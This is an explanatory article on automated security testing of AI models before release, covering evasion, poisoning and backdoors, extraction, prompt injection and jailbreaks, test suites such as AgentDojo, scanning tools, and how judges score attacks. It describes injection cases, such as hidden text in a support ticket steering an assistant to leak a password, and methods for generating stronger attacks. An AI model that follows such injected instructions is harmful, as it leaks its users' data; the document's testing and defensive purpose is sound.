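# Automated security testing of AI models before deployment

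## What is tested and against which attacks

Automated security testing of AI models before deployment uses software to attack a model, or a product built on one, and compares the results with limits its makers set in advance. If a version exceeds the limits, it normally goes back for repair; otherwise, it can be released. The practice combines the release testing of ordinary software with research on how to fool machine-learning systems. It applies to spam filters, face recognition, chatbots, and agents (programs that let a language model act through tools such as a web browser or a command line).

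### The model and the system around it

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted until inputs yield useful outputs. Few people use a model on its own. When a customer types a question into a bank's support chatbot, for example, the system puts the bank's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the customer's message. A retrieval step looks up passages in the bank's documents and adds them. Tools may turn the model's text into an action, such as opening an account record or sending an email. Guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model, screen inputs and outputs. Changing any of these parts can change the security of the whole system, even if the model stays the same.

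Testers need to define the system under test, which is the exact combination of model, system prompt, filters, tools and settings they are testing. *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, rejects testing a model in isolation, because a wrong output may have a negligible effect or may cause everything that depends on it to fail. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, recommends sending attacks through the system's own interface, with the filters, permissions and configuration used in production, rather than straight to the model. The system can perform better or worse than the model alone, because a filter may stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, and a tool may turn a harmless error into a leaked customer file.

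*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, uses "deployment" for putting a model into any live environment, whether inside a company's application or behind an interface open to the public. One model can have many deployments. Its developer deploys it by selling access, and a bank deploys it again by building a chatbot on it. The chatbot has the model's weaknesses and some new ones, starting with the customer data it can reach, so the developer's test results cannot replace the bank's own. A model is harder to secure when anyone can download its parameters, because outsiders can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything and run it without the developer's guardrails.

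### The attack classes

Before choosing attacks, testers write a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, through which channels, and what they could gain. Much of the vocabulary comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, make it behave wrongly, or extract private information. For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker wants the system to produce something its owner has forbidden.

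Evasion is the oldest class of attack. The attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it, often in a way that people do not notice or do not mind. Researchers have misled road-sign classifiers with a few black and white stickers. Real attackers tend to use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition to claim unemployment benefits, some of them with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. Tests that use only mathematically optimised distortions could miss all of these attacks.

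Data poisoning happens during training, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Tests before release can only look for the effects of poisoning that has already happened. Indiscriminate poisoning usually reduces accuracy, but a backdoor can leave accuracy on normal inputs intact because they almost never contain the trigger. Some poisoning starts only after release, when a model continues to learn from new data, so tests before release cannot detect it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

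Two further classes of attack target confidential information. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out a model's design or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often build the copy so they can study it and use it to prepare other attacks. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can be harmful in itself. For example, if the data came from patients with a rare disease, membership discloses the diagnosis.

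Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the system reads while working for someone else. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. For example, an email assistant may open a malicious message and forward the user's private mail to the attacker.

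A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. The attacker is normally the user, who is trying to get around the developer's restrictions. Jailbreaks and injections share many techniques, but testers need different evidence for each. They look for forbidden content in the answer when testing for jailbreaks, but to detect an injection they often have to check for actions the user never requested, such as sending an email or changing a file.

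Finally, resource exhaustion attacks make a system slow, expensive or unavailable. Vassilev and colleagues describe inputs that increase a model's computing time and energy use, and short injected texts that make a chatbot do a long, pointless task before it answers.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Even so, recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Developers testing their own model can use either approach. They can also choose between static attacks, which are written beforehand and replayed unchanged, and adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the defence.

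### What security testing is not

Accuracy benchmarks measure how often a model is right on inputs typical of its normal work, while security tests use inputs an adversary would choose, however unusual. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust against attack, and systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy. OWASP accordingly lists performance validation as a separate activity, though it is also useful for security because a change in normal performance can be a sign of poisoning.

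The line between automated testing and red teaming is less clear, partly because "red teaming" has several meanings. OWASP counts security testing as part of AI red teaming, whether people or programs carry it out. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by adversarial methods, but they also list "broad automated vulnerability assessments" separately from red teaming by experts. The useful distinction is between manual and automated work. A skilled person can find an attack that nobody has written down, while software can run thousands of known attacks against every new version and produce results that can be compared across versions. People still have to invent the attacks that the software repeats, and OWASP describes fitting them to a particular product as creative work that requires an understanding of the system.

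The most harmful confusion is between security testing and tests of offensive capability, which measure whether a model can itself carry out cyberattacks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or breaking into a network. The model is the attacker in those tests and the target in security testing. Both go by names like "AI cyber evaluation", and a single experiment can belong to both. For example, a tester tries to make a coding assistant write an exploit for a known flaw in a web server by using a jailbreak. This tests the assistant's own security by showing whether its safeguards hold, and its offensive capability by showing whether any exploit it writes works.

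Tests of a model's safeguards and tests of its hacking ability can give different results. A weak model may comply at once with a harmful request but write code that does not run, so its safeguards have failed but little harm is done. If a strong model refuses every request, evaluators have to switch off its safeguards to find out what it could do. A system with little hacking skill can also be a victim of an attack. An assistant that could not break into anything can still hand over its user's inbox to an attacker who sends it the right email.

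### Why ordinary software tests do not suffice

A conventional software test gives a program an input and compares the output with the expected one. This works because the program does the same thing each time, somebody knows the right answer, and the program treats its input as data to process. Testers cannot rely on any of these conditions with AI systems, especially language models.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Developers can in theory remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token. But the AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial interfaces to language models still return different answers to the same question at that setting. An attack that fails once may therefore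 succeed on the tenth attempt. OWASP advises running each test several times and reporting rates. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

The right answer is often just as uncertain. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) call the difficulty of determining the expected result the test oracle problem, and treat it as the main challenge of the field. ETSI attributes it to the kind of tasks developers use machine learning for. Tasks such as recognising objects in road traffic are too open-ended to specify completely, and without a complete specification there is no objective list of correct outputs to test against. Security testers can sometimes avoid this problem, because they don't need to know the ideal summary of a malicious email to know that the assistant must not forward the inbox. They lose this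 advantage when they have to judge whether an answer is harmful, since that can depend on the audience and on how easily people could find the same information elsewhere.

From the statistical nature of machine learning ETSI draws a conclusion that suits reliability better than security. A single failed run, on this view, does not by itself indicate a fault, and testers should weight each test case by how probable it is in real use:

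weighted failure rate = (summed probability of the failed cases) ÷ (summed probability of all cases run)

If a model fails one of a hundred test inputs, its plain failure rate is 1%. If that input accounts for only a millionth of the real traffic that the hundred represent, the failure rate weighted by traffic is one in a million. The weighted rate is sensible for a system that faces only accidents, but not for one that faces an adversary, who will look for the failing input and send it on purpose, as often as it works. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test, and not to dismiss a high-impact outcome merely because they seldom observed it.

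The last difficulty is specific to language models, which receive the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation, and no current defence against prompt injection gives full protection.

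Every place where outside text enters the system is a possible point of attack. Testers cannot list every dangerous input, because the same request can be written in Morse code, in a language that is rare in the model's safety training, or as a picture made of typed characters. In one experiment, a chatbot blocked a forbidden word in plain English but gave the harmful information when the word was written as a picture of this kind.

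### Origins in software release testing

Automatic release blocking comes from software engineering. Teams that practise continuous integration frequently merge their changes into a shared codebase, and a server runs automated tests on each change. A quality gate is a step in this process that stops any version whose results fall short. The equivalent in AI security is a release gate, which blocks any version without the required test results.

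*The ML Test Score*, published by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google in 2017, was an influential early attempt to bring this discipline to machine learning. It set out 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the four area totals, so a team with six points in three areas and one in the fourth scored one, which according to the rubric may indicate "serious holes in reliability". In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no test was used by more than 80% of them.

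Breck and colleagues had already described several features of today's release gates. An automated system had to "either bless the model or veto it" before a new model could serve real traffic. They also described two kinds of threshold for passing a test. An absolute threshold, such as an error below 5% on a given group of users or items, catches a bad model. A relative threshold, such as a change in error of less than 1% from the version already in service, catches a sudden decline that would still fall within a loose absolute limit.

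The rubric's tests guard against accidents such as stale data, untested code and numerical errors, so a system could earn full marks without anyone having tried to deceive it. Even the privacy test is mainly about programming mistakes that expose personal information. Later standards go somewhat further. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* adapts an established series of software-testing standards to AI and selects tests according to risk, and a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, covers AI security specifically. Thresholds also mean something different when there is an attacker. A 5% limit on ordinary errors refers to the inputs a model will meet in normal use, which developers can sample, whereas a 5% limit on successful attacks depends on which attacks the testers put into the test suite, the fixed and versioned collection of cases that they run together.

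## What a security test suite contains

A security test suite is a set of test cases, each of which pairs an attack with a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends choosing tests based on the threats in the product's threat model, so the suites for two products may have little in common.

### From threat model to test case

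OWASP gives the example of a support desk assistant that answers tickets and can call tools, including one that retrieves passwords. Suppose the threat model includes an outsider using a ticket to obtain the main database password. To turn this threat into a test case, the tester must specify the attacker, the channel, the attack, the starting state, the expected behaviour and the scoring rule.

The attacker is anyone who can open a ticket. They can't read the system prompt, so the attack has to work without knowledge of it. The channel is the text of the ticket. The attack is an indirect prompt injection that tells the assistant to fetch the password and put it in its answer, written in white on a white background so that staff will not notice it. The starting state is everything the assistant can see or use when the test begins: the system prompt, tools, permissions and stored data, with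 a dummy password in place of the real one. The expected behaviour is that the assistant answers any genuine question in the ticket without fetching the password.

OWASP scores the attack by the assistant's tool use rather than its answer. The attack succeeds if the assistant calls the password tool and then sends data outside by any means. In a cruder example, the tester asks a chatbot for John's phone number and counts any series of digits in the reply as a leak. That rule would also flag a harmless order number, and it would miss a phone number spelled out in words. OWASP considers checking downstream effects more effective than scanning the model's text.

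Small changes to a test case can change its result. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, applied two scoring rules to the same kind of attack. The strict rule counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's goal with the right details. The relaxed rule also counted failed attempts, so an agent that tried to pay the attacker but got the account number wrong was compromised only under the relaxed rule.

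The same study shows how much results depend on the starting state. With the default system prompt, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. But the researchers found from the run records that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They therefore switched to a system prompt that told the agent it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. The original zero partly reflected the agent's hesitation, so a company could have learned little from it about a product that acts without asking.

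OWASP suggests starting a suite with known attacks from public collections or testing tools. Testers set aside the attacks whose success the owner would accept, but keep them in case the owner becomes less tolerant. They then adapt the rest to the product. For instance, a car dealer's chatbot needs attacks that try to make it quote prices. Finally, they add ordinary, harmless inputs, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every attack test.

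### The layers of a suite

A team can do some tests before running the model. Certain file formats can carry program code that runs as soon as software loads the model, so a downloaded model may contain malicious code. ETSI includes this attack, called a serialization attack, in its threat model for a fraud detector. Scanners look for such code and for known flaws in the software libraries the system depends on. ETSI also recommends that developers publish a cryptographic hash of each model version, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. If the user computes the same hash, the file is the one the developer released. A matching hash can't rule out poisoned training data, since the developer may have released a poisoned model without knowing it.

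Evasion tests look for altered inputs that fool a predictive model. OWASP begins by asking which alterations an attacker could really make, because a precise change to a few pixels is useless if the system only sees the world through a low-resolution camera. Testers often express the limit as a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, three common norms are:

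- L0 = the number of i for which δᵢ is not zero
- L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²)
- L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so it has a small L0 norm (the number of pixels changed) and a large L∞ norm (the largest change to any pixel). Faint noise across the whole image has a large L0 norm and a small L∞ norm. A suite that limits only one of these norms may leave out attacks that are easy to carry out, and OWASP asks for both localised and diffuse searches.

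The search method depends on what the attacker knows. If attackers could obtain the model's parameters, testers use a method such as Projected Gradient Descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the model's error and trims any change that exceeds the limit. If attackers see only the outputs, testers use methods that try changes and keep those that help. Testers can also attack a surrogate, a separate model that does a similar job, and see whether the same inputs fool the target. OWASP gives the example of a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. Direct attacks find nothing harmful, but the threat model includes a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so the tester trains a surrogate on a database of horse pictures. Some inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the real system, and the system fails the test because one of them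 does so harmfully.

In an extraction test, the tester sends the model a fixed number of queries, trains a copy on the answers, and measures how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs. A membership test compares the model's answers on training records with its answers on similar records that were not in its training data. If the tester can tell the two groups apart better than by guessing, the model leaks information about whose records it was trained on. A common fix is to make the model's answers less precise. ETSI suggests that a fraud detector could return a broad risk level instead of an exact score. Testers can then repeat the attack to see whether the change helped.

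Prompt injection tests have to cover every channel through which outside text reaches the model. OWASP lists user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. For a system that retrieves documents, OWASP recommends feeding a malicious document through the real import process and checking that a search returns it before testing whether the model follows its instructions. If testers skip the search check, they may credit the model with resisting a document it never received. They should also plant attacks in documents that rank low in the search results, since those sometimes reach the model too.

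*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) measured how much the channel matters by giving 13 language models the same attack text in two places. One was the output of a tool, where most benchmarks put it, and the other was the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

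For most models, the gap between the two channels was far smaller than for these two. Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of a model's two success rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. But testers can't know beforehand which models are consistent. When Sakib and colleagues predicted each model's weaker channel from its results on three groups of tasks, they were right about the fourth group 76.9% of the time. A suite that tests only the channel predicted to be weaker would therefore miss the weaker one in almost a quarter of cases.

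Jailbreak tests are either single-turn or multi-turn. OWASP runs the two separately because success in single-turn tests does not predict success in multi-turn tests. In a multi-turn attack, the tester gradually rephrases a forbidden request over a long conversation, and a safeguard that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Leakage tests try to extract secrets such as phone numbers, access tokens, the system prompt or another customer's files. To test whether customers' files can leak, OWASP recommends querying the search index directly, without the model, using different users' credentials. The test fails if the index returns a passage the user has no right to see, even if the model would not have used it. Testers should also check that documents deleted at the source are also gone from the index and any caches.

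Tool permissions also need testing. The tester sends forged tool calls straight to the software that is supposed to approve or reject them. If only a sentence in the system prompt stops an assistant from issuing refunds above £100, a forged call for £5,000 will go through, and a prompt injection may also succeed. These tests are among the easiest in the suite to run and interpret, because ordinary software returns the same result every time. In a thought experiment from ETSI, the tester gives a security specialist a list of the system's tools and permissions and asks what harm the specialist could do with them.

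The last layer tests performance under load, which ETSI includes in its tests for a chatbot. OWASP recommends filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), making tools return errors, and submitting malformed or oversized documents. For resource exhaustion attacks, the useful measurements are the time and cost of each request.

### How the threat model changes the suite

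ETSI's guide uses four example systems throughout. One is a chatbot that a company builds on another firm's language model for its staff and customers. Another is a fraud detector that a software company develops by further training a model anyone can download. The other two are language models themselves. A technology company sells access to one, and a small organisation gives the other away for legal work.

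| System | Main concerns in the threat model | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Indirect injection through uploaded PDFs; abuse of features it doesn't need, such as image input | Injection through PDFs, common attacks on language-model applications, ordinary software flaws, load |
| Fraud detector | Poisoning, tampering, serialization attacks, evasion, extraction and inference | Evasion; security of the application, its interface and the platform |
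| Commercial language model | Jailbreaks, overreliance by users, social and legal consequences | Adversarial robustness, extraction, memorised training data, jailbreaks, bias |
| Open-access language model | As for the commercial model | As for the commercial model, with help from volunteers and a published summary |

The chatbot's operator has no access to the provider's training process, so it has to concentrate on what it added. The fraud detector's makers control part of the training, so their threat model includes the development environment. Because their system reads transactions, a large collection of jailbreaks would not help them.

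A system's purpose can matter as much as its design. ETSI rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The difference makes sense because job applicants write the documents that a recruitment system reads and have a motive to influence it.

As an example of what fraud testers should report, ETSI describes a detector that rejects fewer evasion attacks when a transaction involves a vendor the customer has already used legitimately. An average over all attacks would hide this weakness. To find it, testers have to include customers with purchase histories in the suite's starting states and report results for them separately.

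ETSI's advice on the open-access model is less convincing. It recommends the same tests as for the commercial model, adapted to a smaller budget, and safety measures to disable uses other than legal work. Retraining can remove such measures, so a suite for this model should include attackers who retrain it. The commercial provider can largely ignore these attackers as long as its model's parameters stay secret.

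### AgentDojo and its successors

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used suite for testing agents against prompt injection. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a Slack messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has dummy data and tools that can read and change it, with 74 tools across the four.

A test combines a user task with an injection task. In a banking test, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The software puts the attacker's instruction in text that an outsider could have written and that the agent will read while doing the user's task. The agent then runs until it finishes, calling as many tools as it needs.

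Two separate pieces of code score the result by examining the agent's answer and the state of the simulated workplace. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The 2024 version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Within each workplace, every user task meets every injection task, which produces 629 cases:

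(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the injection, without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The utility scores are needed to identify an agent that does nothing, because its attack success rate would be a perfect zero.

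An incompetent agent can also look secure, because it may try to obey the attacker but fail at the task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. They were still poor assistants by today's standards, and all solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. To check competence, AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's request, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a baseline. If the agent fails even then, its failure to achieve the goal under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

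The suite has grown since 2024 and now has over 900 combinations. Part of the growth came from the US government's version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which added attacks that steal data in bulk and a command-line environment for testing whether an attacker can run code on the machine. *AgentDojo-Inspect* also fixed bugs and removed some low-quality tasks.

Scores from different versions of a test suite are hard to compare. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which runs the suite on the evaluation framework Inspect, lists its results for one attack beside those from the original leaderboard. The attack success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are close, at 8.5% on Inspect and 7.3% on the original leaderboard, but for GPT-4o they are 31.4% and 47.7%. The model and attack have the same names in both versions, but Inspect uses its own code to run the agent and call tools, and its copy of the tasks may also differ.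 A developer who switched from the original to the Inspect version between releases could mistake a change in the test for a 16-point improvement in security.

Newer suites extend AgentDojo but have not replaced it. AgentDyn, from 2026, adds shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub, and everyday errands. It has 60 harder user tasks and 560 injection cases, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026). DTap, also from 2026, has more than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields and imitates real products such as PayPal and Google Workspace. *SecPO* (2026), a study on training models to resist prompt injection, used all three suites. DTap is the closest of the three to the systems companies use. AgentDojo's main advantage is that it has many earlier results to compare with.

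### Replayed, mutated and generated attacks

Many suites replay static attacks. This takes few resources, and since every version of the system faces the same text, changes in the score are easy to interpret. But a defence can learn to recognise the wording. Debenedetti and colleagues foresaw this and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, yet many researchers continued to use the handwritten attack that came with it.

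Mutation is a modest improvement in which software alters a known attack by replacing words with synonyms, encoding the text or changing its formatting. OWASP includes this step but gives it little weight in estimating risk. In its view, withstanding these variations mainly shows that a system can stop people who make no effort, because tools for producing the variations are easy to obtain.

In the third method, a language model writes new attacks and revises them according to the results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) adds such an attacker to AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It starts with existing injections and ranks them by how many user requests they hijack. A language model uses the ranking to suggest why some attacks worked better than others and what kind of defence may be present, then writes a new attack. The software tests this attack on the agent and adds its score to the ranking. After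 six rounds, it keeps the best new attack. The attacker receives only the success rate of each attempt, with no access to the model's parameters or information about which defence is in use.

The table gives attack success rates for four defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The first three filter the text that tools return, and DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent may do.

| Defence | Handwritten attack | Generated attacks |
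|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard stopped every replayed attack and would have had a perfect score in a static suite, but an attacker given six attempts to rewrite an attack got through in more than a quarter of cases. The result also depends on the model behind the filter. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to only 4.6%.

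Generated attacks can be weaker than handwritten ones. With no defence in place, the best of four earlier attack generators succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 23.1% of cases, compared with 52.4% for AutoDojo. The handwritten attack did much better than those earlier generators, succeeding in at least 43% of cases in every category of task. Even AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the handwritten attack against weak defences, partly because Ma and colleagues required its attacks to differ from the ones it started with. A suite that replaced its old attacks with generated ones could therefore become less effective.

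A replayed attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the handwritten attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter added to that model would have looked nearly perfect. Testers can avoid crediting the defence for such failures by also running each attack with the defence switched off.

Ma and colleagues found that the success of attacks also depends on how precisely the user states the task, a factor most suites ignore. Some requests contain every detail, such as a new address to put on file. Others leave a detail to be found in a document, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The vaguest leave the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Against PIGuard, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% with open-ended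 ones. When the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document says, an attack can look like an ordinary entry in that document, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has nothing to detect. Suites made up of fully specified requests will therefore underestimate the risk to a product whose users often make open-ended ones.

The methods work best together because replayed attacks show whether a new version of the model is worse than the last, while generated attacks reveal what the fixed set is missing. Testers can add each successful generated attack to the next version of the suite, but it then becomes a static attack that defences may learn to recognise.

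### Testing tools

Few developers write all of this themselves. One free tool for language models is garak. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it can test anything from a bare model to a complete application with guardrails and tools. It has more than 190 "probes", each of which sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure. Some replay fixed text and others adapt to the answers. Optional "buffs" paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts. "Detectors" then check each response for the failure that the probe was designed to cause.

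By default, garak sends each prompt five times. For each combination of probe and detector, it reports how many responses were acceptable and marks the result as a failure if any were not. It also saves a full record of the run and a separate log of successful attacks, which developers can use to reproduce a problem. In one comparison in its documentation, an older GPT-3 model was vulnerable to encoded injections in only two formats, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. Perhaps the older model could not decode the other formats, which would fit the pattern that Debenedetti and colleagues found among agents.

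Inspect, by contrast, is a general framework for running evaluations, and its security tests come from suites such as AgentDojo. A tester can choose the model, agent, tasks and attack, or turn off the injections to measure ordinary usefulness. The suite's own code scores the results, and Inspect keeps logs that testers can read in a viewer. Its public version of AgentDojo includes only the handwritten attack. According to Inspect Evals, US and UK government researchers have developed better attacks but have not released them, so anyone who relies on the default settings is running a fairly weak test.

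For predictive models, the main option is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, originally from IBM. According to OWASP's September 2024 review of ten open-source tools, it includes tests for evasion, model extraction, membership inference and some kinds of poisoning. It works with text, images, audio, video and tables. Microsoft's PyRIT is a programming library for attacking language models, so testers have to code their own procedure around it. Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks and red teaming in one toolkit.

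One tool is seldom enough. According to the same review's tables, only one of the ten tools covered indirect prompt injection, and none covered denial of service, disclosure of data or dangerous content in outputs. Some of these gaps have since closed. OWASP listed only evasion and direct injection for garak, which now also has probes for leaked data, instructions hidden in other text, attacks on downstream software, and agents. But a general tool has no built-in test for a rule specific to one assistant, such as never issuing a refund above £100, so developers still have to write tests for their own data, tools and permissions.

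### OWASP's lists and guides

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the most common checklist for deciding which risks a suite should cover. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) presents the current edition, published in August 2026, as having updated rankings that draw on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give the same order:

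1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Improper output handling moved furthest, from fifth place in the 2025 edition to last. Unbounded consumption, which includes resource exhaustion attacks, rose from tenth to sixth. Excessive agency, or giving a system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly.

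The ranking describes applications in general and is a poor guide to how much testing a particular product needs. A chatbot that writes directly into web pages should have thorough tests for improper output handling, even though that risk is at the bottom of the list. Not every entry is a class of attack; a model can produce misinformation without an attacker, for example. Two of the higher entries, supply chain and poisoning, concern events before the model reaches the tester. For these, scans and records are often more useful than attacks on the finished system.

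The Top 10 is a list of risks rather than a set of tests. OWASP's guide to AI security testing, the source of many of the methods above, provides test procedures. A separate project, the OWASP AI Testing Guide, is still in OWASP's incubator, its category for early-stage projects.

Tools can link their tests to the list. For example, garak labels each probe with the OWASP risks it covers, so a tester can run every probe for prompt injection and group the results by category. A label shows that some test for a risk exists, but not how many attacks it contains or which channels it reaches. OWASP therefore recommends that testers set a minimum coverage beforehand, including which parts of the system they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. It also recommends reporting any untested threat as a finding.

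## How a test decides whether an attack succeeded

The judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether a test attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counted as successful. If the judge is often wrong, a team may release a vulnerable system or spend weeks repairing a sound one.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest method is an exact check, which uses ordinary code to look for a planted secret in the output, a forbidden tool call or a changed file. In tests of prompt injection, the injected text can also include an instruction to output a particular word. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a study on training models to resist injection, describes "witness words" that almost always appear if the model follows the injection and almost never appear otherwise.

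As with OWASP's support desk assistant, checking what an agent does is safer than checking what it writes, because an agent may quote the attacker's account number while warning its user about a malicious email. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted text appears in the details that the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment.

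Exact checks suit most classes of attack. Testers know the correct label in an evasion test and which records were in the training data in a membership test, and they can directly measure the resources a resource exhaustion attack uses. Injection and leakage tests allow exact checks when the attacker is trying to trigger a specific action or extract a planted secret. Exact checks use almost no compute and give the same result every time, and instructions in the text being checked can't hijack them.

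The weakness of these checks is that they apply the success condition literally. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to forward all of a user's unread emails. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that AgentDojo's check counts the attack as failed if even one email is missing. An attacker who received nine out of ten emails would be unlikely to consider that a failure, so testers should base the check on the harm, for example by counting the attack as successful if any email is forwarded.

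A test can seldom check exactly whether a jailbreak succeeded, because that depends on the meaning of a free-text reply. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried a judge that only looked for refusal phrases. When they added a compliant-sounding sentence to the start of each of 287 refusals that the judge had scored correctly, it marked all of them as unsafe.

To judge free-text answers, testers can use a classifier trained on labelled examples, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or give a general language model a rubric (a written set of criteria). According to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, trained classifiers are more consistent but may not work well outside the purpose they were trained for. Language models with a rubric are more flexible, but their verdicts can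 vary between runs and favour longer answers. Human reviewers are too slow to read every answer, but IMDA considers it crucial that experts check a smaller sample.

### What counts as success

Whether a judge scores an answer correctly depends on how the test defines success. Partial answers, such as four of the seven steps in a dangerous procedure, are one case where definitions differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, rates answers from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or higher as harmful, which includes incomplete instructions with heavy caveats. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires specific, actionable guidance that is relevant to the request, and counts generic or hedged answers as failed attacks. The broad definition measures whether the model's safeguards failed, while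 the strict one comes closer to measuring whether the attacker gained anything.

A test must also decide how to count an answer that sounds harmful but is useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because the model was willing to write it. *RASET* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, found that judges that ignored quality overestimated success, largely because they counted garbled or nearly useless text. Accepting only answers with the highest quality score removed these false alarms but missed harmful answers that left out some detail. The study instead accepted answers with either of the two highest scores, which agreed best with human labels. Even a strict definition can't establish that instructions would work. Timm and colleagues' labellers were not subject experts, so for technical requests they judged only whether an answer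 was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess.

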